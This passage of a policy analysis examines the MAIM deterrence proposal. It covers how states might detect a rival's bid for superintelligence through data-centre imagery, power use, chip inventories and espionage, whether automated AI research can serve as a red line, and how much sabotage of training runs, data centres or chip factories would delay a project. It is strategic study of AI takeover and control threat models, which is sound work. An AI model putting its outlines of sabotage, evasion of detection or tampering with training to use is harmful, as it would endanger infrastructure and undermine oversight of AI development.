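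Comparing public models may understate the American lead, because companies do not release everything they build. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. But if American companies keep their best systems internal for longer, the gap between public models will become an increasingly poor measure of the gap between the best models.

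American secrecy could also slow Chinese progress. Chinese companies have learned from American models through distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation on an industrial scale, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so it would not work on a model that only its developer's staff could use. A rival would have to steal the weights or make the discovery itself.

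Knowing that something is possible can be a large part of discovering how to do it. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think competitors learned where to look from o1's success. They would not get that help from a secret project either.

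The United States has a larger and probably more durable lead in computing. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Somebody can copy a model in hours, but building advanced chip factories takes years. Arbel and Tokson themselves cite the machines that print advanced chips as a technology where a lead has lasted for decades.

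Chips would matter even more in a recursion, because every AI doing the research has to run on them. If China stole a model but had a ninth of the computing power, it could run only about a ninth as many copies at the same speed. This limit is the best answer to the argument from theft. It would matter less if Chinese companies found ways to do the same research with far less computing power, and the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to try.

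### How much AI research can AI do?

AI's ability to do research is improving quickly. The evaluation group METR (2026) measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, METR reported that this length grew from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. It was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks were largely in software, which makes up much of AI research.

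*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. If the forecast is right, governments may have to decide within months how to treat a recursion.

Choosing what to research seems harder for AI than doing the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Systems with such poor judgement would still need people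 to direct them, so they would not meet the definition of a recursion. But the test covers only safety proposals, and AI may need less judgement in research where it can try thousands of ideas and measure which ones work.

Mazarr's view that change will be gradual looks weaker than it would have a year earlier, at least for research done on computers. His point about factories and physical testing still stands. No one has shown that a state could gain a decisive military lead within a few years, but a government could reasonably fear that a rival would.

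### Does MAIM already describe the world?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and they advised states to preserve and stabilise it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the description with the advice, and the defender who replied to them conceded that it could have been clearer. The distinction matters because the description could be right and the advice wrong, if states did sabotage one another and war resulted, while the advice might be sound even if no state yet made such threats.

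The description is most accurate about vulnerability, since AI projects are exposed to spying and probably to some forms of sabotage. But deterrence also requires that states intend to use the threat and that their rivals know this. Hendrycks told Frazier in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was discussing the idea yet. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If these accounts are right, neither government believes it is approaching defeat.

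Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, alleges that China is already subverting American AI development as well as stealing from it. Mahmood wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that wants Congress to take the offensive. Even if the allegation is true, sabotage meant to help China catch up differs from a threat to stop any American bid for superintelligence.

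Delaney put numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence;
- if so, a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months;
- if that happened too, a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one person's judgements, and raising each to 80% would roughly double the result, to 51%.

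Neither government appears to have taken an official position on MAIM. Shortly after publication, Hendrycks said that he had discussed it with people in Washington, including some in the building that houses much of the White House staff, and that those interested in AI had received it well. Official US policy has since moved in the opposite direction. Arbel and Tokson quote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan covers markets and technical standards as well as military power, so it does not announce a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, but a suspicious rival might read it that way.

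The idea of attacking data centres drew more public attention in September 2026, after Stokes's report appeared. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described the report's discussion of how a state behind in AGI might sabotage the leader through infiltration or cyberattack. Chinese media focused on possible military strikes. *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (看看新闻全球眼, 2026), a news item whose headline attributes such talk to American anxiety, reported that Stokes wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence a strike would require. Neither Stokes, who no longer works for the US government, nor the expert quoted in response, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, was giving an official view.

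The Chinese foreign ministry responded that month to the accusations of distillation. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own efforts and called for the two countries to cooperate on AI. Mao did not mention sabotage or superintelligence, and Beijing has not publicly stated a red line for American AI research.

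## Could a state tell when a rival's AI project had become a threat?

The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if other states would notice the bid in time. An AI project leaves physical traces, especially its data centres. But a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is used to run a chatbot or to design the next generation of AI.

### Buildings, power and chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper images show the cooling equipment, and analysts count the units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. A whole site draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

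A site's power use gives a rough idea of how many chips it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, draw about 130 megawatts. A site drawing 1,000 megawatts, as much as a million American homes, could therefore run roughly 600,000 of them.

Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, concludes that outsiders could detect most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by satellite, but that the search becomes intractable as the minimum size of site they look for falls. A site with that much computing power draws about 13 megawatts, and the world has between 335 and 1,325 known data centres above 10 megawatts. A state could also power a hidden site with a reactor like those on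 aircraft carriers. The amount of work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, computing that takes 130 megawatts today would take about 12 in five years.

Sales records and spies can also help a state learn about a rival's AI project. Epoch has located the sites that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Governments can probably do better, since Epoch looks only for sites it can confirm from public sources. But the Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, describes Epoch's project as tracking construction within the United States, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of how well outsiders can locate AI sites in China.

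Even if a state could count every chip in a rival's AI project, it would learn only how much computing the project could do, not what the project was using the chips for or how efficiently.

### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that MAIM depends on monitoring that neither the United States nor China can do reliably. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. If the United States then attacked, it could start a war over a threat that did not exist. Analysts might also miss a new model design and learn of it only when China already had superintelligence.

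Arnold's main example of a missed breakthrough is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less hardware. He concludes that governments must watch for better algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning from less data, as well as counting chips. He quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had given no warning. This is indirect evidence, since officials might have ignored a warning or kept quiet about one. But DeepSeek released R1 openly, and a project that its government wanted to hide would be harder to spot.

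Unless its evidence improves, an intelligence service can miss fewer threats only by raising more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose five of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. If the service raises the alarm on fairly weak evidence, it catches 90% of the real bids but also flags 10% of the ordinary projects. If it waits for strong evidence, it flags only 1% of the ordinary projects but catches only 60% of the real bids.

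| Evidence required | Real bids caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.5 of 5 | 9.5 of 95 | 32% |
| Strong | 3 of 5 | about 1 of 95 | 76% |

About two in three alarms are false if the service accepts weak evidence, but it misses two of the five real bids if it requires strong evidence. Arnold fears that governments would act on weak evidence, because they could lose their independence if they missed a bid.

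He also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This seems less likely than it would be with vulnerable nuclear weapons, because destroying a rival's data centre does not destroy its missiles or stop its hackers. Attacking first therefore does little to protect a state's own data centres. The greater danger is that a government attacks on poor evidence because it thinks it will soon be too late.

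Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM is supposed to make the race safer, and it can't if governments don't know which projects to threaten.

### Spying inside the companies

Someone inside a company can find out what its chips are doing. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because security at American companies is lax and the Chinese state can watch its own citizens far more closely. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which gives the United States one advantage. Each government would still have to follow many companies with staff and computers at several sites.

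A spy who copies research notes to learn how close a rival is to superintelligence also obtains the methods for building it, and the rival can't tell whether the spy wanted to measure its progress or steal its methods. A state that feared sabotage could plant documents that understated its progress. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that security would have to be weak enough for rival governments to observe the project, yet strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other non-state groups.

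*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which a small METR team, with Anthropic's help, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But its estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

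That range is too wide to help a state much in deciding when to act. A project that would take 24 months to reach a dangerous threshold at the old pace would take about 22 months at 1.1 times that pace and about eight months at 2.9 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. A spy might see things that METR did not, since METR had no unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, but even a foreign government that stole everything the company knew might not have a clear answer about whether the project had become a threat.

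### Models that outsiders cannot test

Published models are the easiest evidence to get because anyone can test them, but they are a poor guide to a company's most advanced work, since Anthropic and OpenAI hold back far more powerful models. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people inside the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

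Including internal models changes estimates of how fast AI is improving, as well as how good it is. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included, so a foreign intelligence service that relied on testing public models could have missed it.

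Even a company can find its own best models hard to assess. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily but which it did not plan to release. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

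Company statements can also mislead outsiders. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. The two versions were consistent, but a reader of the public one could easily have inferred a much smaller speedup.

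Still, information leaks from these companies. Their employees talk to reporters, and Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. China can therefore learn that a gap exists and some of what the unreleased models can do, but not exactly how large the gap is. The United States would probably learn less about a Chinese company that stopped publishing its models, because its employees would risk more by talking.

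### Automated research as a red line

MAIM's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, assesses this line in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI argues that rivals must be able to monitor a red line and explain it to each other, and that no one should be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it. It considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main weakness.

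One difficulty is that AI takes over research gradually. Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*) reported that Claude's share of the code Anthropic added to its products had risen from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80 per cent in 2026. Code is only part of research, but AI may take over the other parts just as gradually.

A project can also speed up greatly before it crosses the line. This could happen if AI did its share of the research almost instantly while people did the rest at their old speed.

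| Share of research AI does | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The real gains from automation are much smaller than the theoretical ones, because AI takes time to do its work and has to wait for experiments. But a project that was 90% automated might already be pulling far ahead without having crossed the threshold of full automation. METR (2026) made a similar objection in May, when it said an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. MIRI compares gradual automation to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response.

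Drawing the line earlier, at AI that is merely able to automate research, would not solve this problem. A company that trains a better programming assistant also gets a better AI researcher, even if it didn't intend to. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training. Anthropic set an early-warning threshold for its own models, but METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A rival government would find this harder to judge from abroad.

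Rivals may also have little time to respond. Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" to mean how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Deterrence is stable only if rivals can detect and stop the project in less time than that. If they need three months to notice a recursion, one to agree on a response and two to carry it out, a recursion that leads to dominance in five months will succeed.

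### How long would a recursion take?

MIRI warns that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between its start and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time.

Forecasts from late 2026 support the lower end of that range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect automated AI researchers in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. One simple model they consulted puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. In that case, the recursion itself would take less than a year. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that rivals would have months rather than days, but "plenty of time" looks optimistic.

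A government could also use those months only if it knew they had begun, and the forecasts give little help with that. Lifland and colleagues' methods put the automated researcher's arrival anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028, a range longer than the recursion might last. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings implied.

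### Threats to win inspections, and inspections to aim threats

Inspections could answer many of these questions, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threatening sabotage to obtain them. MIRI objects that this is circular. A state would threaten to attack a project that crossed a red line so that its rival would admit inspectors. But without inspectors, the state could not tell whether the project had crossed the line, and the rival, knowing this, would have less reason to take the threat seriously.

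A state that couldn't tell whether a rival's AI project was a threat could instead threaten to attack if the rival refused inspections, since a refusal is easy to see. But a government might refuse to protect military or commercial secrets, and the attack might then hit a harmless project. MIRI thinks the likely solution is to make threats against a wider range of targets, but expects states to resist such threats as blackmail. Even if the threat persuaded the rival to accept inspections, the rival might not show inspectors everything.

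Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more gradual route. States would begin with spying and loosely defined red lines, clarify those lines through continuing talks, and use limited sabotage as a warning if talks failed. Inspections would come later and allow more precise limits. A state can therefore make a threat with only partial knowledge of a rival's project, but false alarms are most likely in the early stages, when states know the least.

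### Can a vague red line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also rely on loose terms such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague.

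Uncertainty about how a rival will respond can make a state cautious. But a government knows when its power grid has gone down, even if its rivals don't know how much damage would bring retaliation. With a recursion, the government making the threat may not know whether the forbidden act has happened. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a court can hear evidence before deciding what was reasonable, while a state worried about a secret AI project has to judge for itself, perhaps in a few weeks.

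A vague threat works better when the threatened state knows it is doing something provocative. A government that had ordered a secret bid for superintelligence would have good reason to worry about such a threat, but a company that was steadily automating its research might never think the threat applied to it.

### Earlier lines on chips and computing power

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or at concentrating enough of them in data centres to develop frontier AI. Rivals could monitor factories and large data centres without having to judge how much of the research was automated. Such limits would also delay many useful kinds of AI. MIRI accepts this because it wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM is meant to let states keep competing. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines, but expect them to depend on inspections.

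An early line would require countries to give up some of the chips and data centres they already have. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip factories to lengthen breakout times, just as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 led countries to scrap warships. They also cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory.

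Inspectors would need to check the sites that a country declared and search for any that it hid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking for hidden rooms and using cameras to ensure that nobody tampers with chips or moves them. To find undeclared sites, inspectors could use infrared images and the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff would also help, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of such sources as highly feasible within a year.

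The inventory would have to be extremely accurate. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, about 200,000 would still be missing, enough for 20 secret sites of 10,000 each. A fixed limit would also become less useful as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a dangerous project halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years, close to the size at which sites become hard to find.

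Limits on chips would work best before anyone has AI that can automate AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that once such models exist, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power, so countries might have to delete the models as well. Inspectors would find it very hard to confirm that no copy remained. If Lifland and colleagues are right, such models could exist before the end of 2027, which leaves about a year to negotiate and start enforcing the limits.

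## Could sabotage stop a rival's AI project?

A state that had detected a rival's bid for superintelligence would still need a way to stop it. MAIM deters mainly by denial, so the rival has to expect its project to fail. If sabotage would only delay the project, a determined government might carry on anyway.

### What an attack could destroy

An attacker could target a training run, a finished model's weights, the data centres, their power supply or the chip factories. The delays below are rough judgements that assume one successful attack on a well-run project in a rich country.

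| Target | What the project loses | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Work since the last sound saved copy | Days to a few months |
| Model weights | Nothing, if a copy survives elsewhere | None, or months to retrain |
| Data centres | Chips and buildings | Months to a year or more |
| Power supply | Running time, though the chips survive | Days to a year or more |
| Chip factories | Chips it would have received later | Years |

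Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. If an attack crashes a run that saves a checkpoint every day, the project loses at most a day of work plus the time for repairs. Hidden tampering wastes more time. If it begins on day 30 of a 90-day run and the developers notice on day 60, they go back to the checkpoint from day 30 and lose a month. If they notice only when the run has finished, they lose two months. MIRI thinks they would probably notice well before the end, because they track a model's performance closely during the main stage of training.

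A saboteur could keep tampering, but it gets harder each time. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an analysis of how far attacks on computing power would set back each country, notes that a cyberattack on important infrastructure usually works only once, because the victim then repairs the flaw. After a few serious incidents, companies might disconnect their most sensitive computers from the internet and screen their staff properly.

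A model's weights are even harder to eliminate than a training run. Destroying one copy achieves nothing if another sits on a disconnected drive in a different city. Even if every copy were destroyed, the developers would still know how they had trained the model, and they could skip the experiments that failed.

Cutting the electricity stops a data centre without destroying its chips, so the project can start again when the power returns, or move some of its work elsewhere in the meantime. The delay could be long if the attack wrecked large transformers, which can take two years or more to replace. A determined government could shorten it by taking transformers from less important users.

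Chip factories would take the longest to rebuild. The same analysis counts no more than about ten factories in the world that make or package the most advanced AI chips, and estimates that losing them would cut future supply by more than 90% for years. But a project can keep using the chips it already has.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could neither defend a large data centre above ground nor bury one in time. Two wars in 2026 showed how exposed these buildings are.

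Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American armed forces. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that Amazon's cloud service in Bahrain was still effectively offline six months later. In the Emirates, the company had given up on recovering data that customers kept only in one of its three zones.

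Amazon had lost much of its capacity in the Gulf, but most of its customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the company had given no date for recovery and that the Emirates were considering underground data centres. Amazon continued to expand worldwide and planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure.

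Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres in the autumn. Russian forces had been hitting Ukrainian ones since mid-September, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, often described as Russia's Google, in three attacks that Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* dates to 8, 9 and 11 October. The attacks hit three of Yandex's six data centres. Two stopped working altogether and the third lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Email, payments and navigation failed across Russia.

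A source in the Russian IT industry expected replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). But within about a month, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of the data that customers kept in its cloud. The company attributed the remaining losses to critical equipment damage and to customers having no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). By early December, users could again reach 99.99% of the files in Yandex's storage service, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported.

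Yandex responded by opening new sites at secret locations and turning on backups by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Ukraine's retaliation did not end the attacks. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data centre owned by the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

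These cases support Hendrycks and colleagues' view that the buildings are vulnerable. Cheap drones reached large commercial sites, including some in a country that was already at war and had air defences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* attributes the weakness to data centres' size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. But organisations can protect much of their data by keeping copies elsewhere. Most of the customers who lost data permanently had kept it in one place, and an AI company is unlikely to do that with its best model.

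Chips are harder to replace than data. The data centres that Ukraine attacked housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American A100 chips. Export restrictions make it hard for Russia to buy more. A Chinese AI project would have a similar problem if it lost chips it had imported or smuggled. An American project could buy replacements as long as the factories in Taiwan kept working.

None of these attacks clearly aimed to stop an AI project. The closest case is an American-Israeli strike in April that damaged a data centre at Sharif University in Tehran. *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (The New Arab, 2026) attributes the report of damage to Iranian state media and describes the site as supporting Iran's AI platform. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside universities. Neither Iran nor Russia is near the forefront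 of AI research, so the attacks on them did not test whether a leading project could recover.

A leading AI project might cope better than Yandex in some ways and worse in others. It can stop for a week without cutting off millions of customers. But training a large model requires many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, so a company that loses its largest site can't easily spread the run across its remaining chips. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to become easier as methods for training across several sites improve.

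### Dozens of targets, or hundreds

Ukraine could badly disrupt Yandex by hitting three sites within reach of its drones. The United States and China would each have to attack many more sites, and do so across an ocean. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM in the month it was proposed. Mazarr later restated the paper's main objection to the threat, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

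*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* puts the number lower, at several dozen, because companies have been concentrating their chips in a few enormous sites. The figure includes the main data centres and the sites in the chip supply chain. Each site could have several buildings or power connections that an attacker would have to destroy separately. Yandex's largest site, which lost only some of its modules, has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. A site drawing 1,000 megawatts is about 16 times as large by power use.

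The attacker would not need to hit everything. A nuclear first strike that misses one submarine could be ruinous for the attacker, whereas an attack on AI that misses one data centre just leaves the rival with that data centre. MIRI objects that partial damage slows a project without stopping it, and that sabotage can deter a state that hopes to dominate the world only if it makes failure almost certain.

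China would find such an attack harder than the United States would, because it would have more sites to destroy and much less ability to strike across the Pacific. The analysis puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 14%, falling to 9% if the United States further restricts Chinese access to foreign chips. China could reach Taiwan's chip factories far more easily than data centres in Texas, but Chinese companies also depend on chips from those factories.

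### How much delay would a large attack cause?

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* estimates the delay using forecasts of each country's computing power and of improvements in software. It assumes that a project would reach superintelligence at a set level of computing, adjusted for better algorithms. It then calculates how much later the project would reach that level if it lost some of its chips, got new ones more slowly, or both.

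Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing chips made little difference, because companies are adding so many new ones. In a simplified example, a country has 100 units of computing power, and the total would otherwise double every year. An attacker destroys 90% of the existing chips, prevents 90% of new ones from being made for three years, or does both.

| | No attack | Existing chips destroyed | New supply cut | Both |
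|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 200 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| After two years | 400 | 310 | 130 | 40 |
| After three years | 800 | 710 | 170 | 80 |

After one year, the attack on existing chips and the attack on new supply have done equal damage. After three years, the country that lost its existing chips has 89% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and the country that lost its new supply has 21%.

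In the analysis, too, attacking the chip factories caused a much longer delay than attacking the data centres, nearly ten times as long at its peak. But attacking factories works best early, before most of the chips a project will need have been made. By the time a government has good evidence that superintelligence is close, the rival may already have installed enough chips. The attacker would then have to hit data centres as well. Combining the two attacks did not make the longest delay much longer, but it kept sabotage useful until later in the race.

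Better software also shortens the delay. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year as algorithms improve, a project that loses three-quarters of its chips can make up the loss in two years without replacing any of them. If AI is automating research and the requirement halves every three months, it takes six months. Recovery would take longer in practice, because researchers and their AI systems need chips for experiments, and losing them would slow the research.

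The victim can also pool its remaining computing power. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its leading AI company owns 25. The company uses 37% of its share to serve customers, as the analysis assumes, which leaves about 16 units for research. An attack then destroys 80% of the country's chips, leaving 20 units. If the government gives the company 90% of these and orders it to stop serving customers, the company has 18 units for research, slightly more than before the attack.

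In the analysis, government pooling of other businesses' chips nearly cancelled the effect of one large attack on both data centres and chip factories. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, the leading American company could end up with more computing power than if China had done nothing, so a limited attack could backfire. This result is fragile, because chips scattered over many sites are less useful than the same number in one place, and the government would be taking them from banks, hospitals and every other business that used them.

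Repeated strikes worked much better. In the most severe case, which amounts to a continuing war against a nuclear power's industry, the attacker destroyed 90% of the victim's existing chips and then 90% of whatever the victim installed each month.

Overall, the analysis suggests that a physical attack would delay a rival's project by roughly one to five years. In the analysis, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. These estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of software progress, and on the victim continuing to build at the planned pace whatever the cost. Investors and insurers might well refuse to fund or insure data centres that a rival had threatened to bomb. If the government didn't replace their money, the delay would be longer.

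A delay of one to five years is a poor basis for a permanent standoff, but it might be enough for the temporary one that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. Whether a delay helps depends on how the two governments use it. If the victim spends the time hiding its project and moving it under military control, the attacker may know less about the project when the delay ends than it did before the sabotage.

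### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

States have more experience of attacking nuclear programmes than AI projects. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. Historians still disagree about whether the attack slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb or sped it up.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor both hindered and spurred Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Before the attack, Iraq had been moving towards the ability to build one without an organised weapons programme. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start a programme in secret, but it also forced Iraqi scientists to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder. Ten years later,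 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

The Stuxnet worm did less physical damage than its fame suggests. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached at Iran's enrichment plant. If the others ran normally, Iran lost roughly a ninth of its output until it replaced the broken machines, which it did within months. Confusion and lost confidence may have hurt Iran more than the loss of centrifuges, but the worm did not stop the programme.

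Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated up to two years. The estimates differed partly because outsiders could see little of the damage underground. International inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which would help Iran rebuild faster if it still has access to it. By March 2026 Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again.

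States have rarely attacked each other's nuclear programs. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers attacks between 1941 and 2000 and cases in which a government seriously considered one. Most of the attacks, such as the Allied raids on Germany's supply of heavy water and Iraq's bombing of an Iranian reactor in the 1980s, took place during wars. Governments considered attacking more often than they attacked. They were more likely to consider or carry out an attack if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

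All three conditions could apply to an American government considering an attack on a Chinese AI project. But the states whose programmes were bombed did not have nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, and also held back. A state planning a maiming attack on the United States or China today would face a far larger nuclear arsenal.

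The comparison fails in other ways too. An AI project is harder to eliminate because a large AI company has many data centres and can copy its most valuable product in hours, whereas Iraq had one reactor of the kind Israel feared. But Iraq could carry on its nuclear work in small, hidden workshops, while a leading AI project currently needs huge numbers of chips from a handful of factories. As long as that remains true, an attacker can target the chip supply, a bottleneck with no close equivalent in the nuclear cases.

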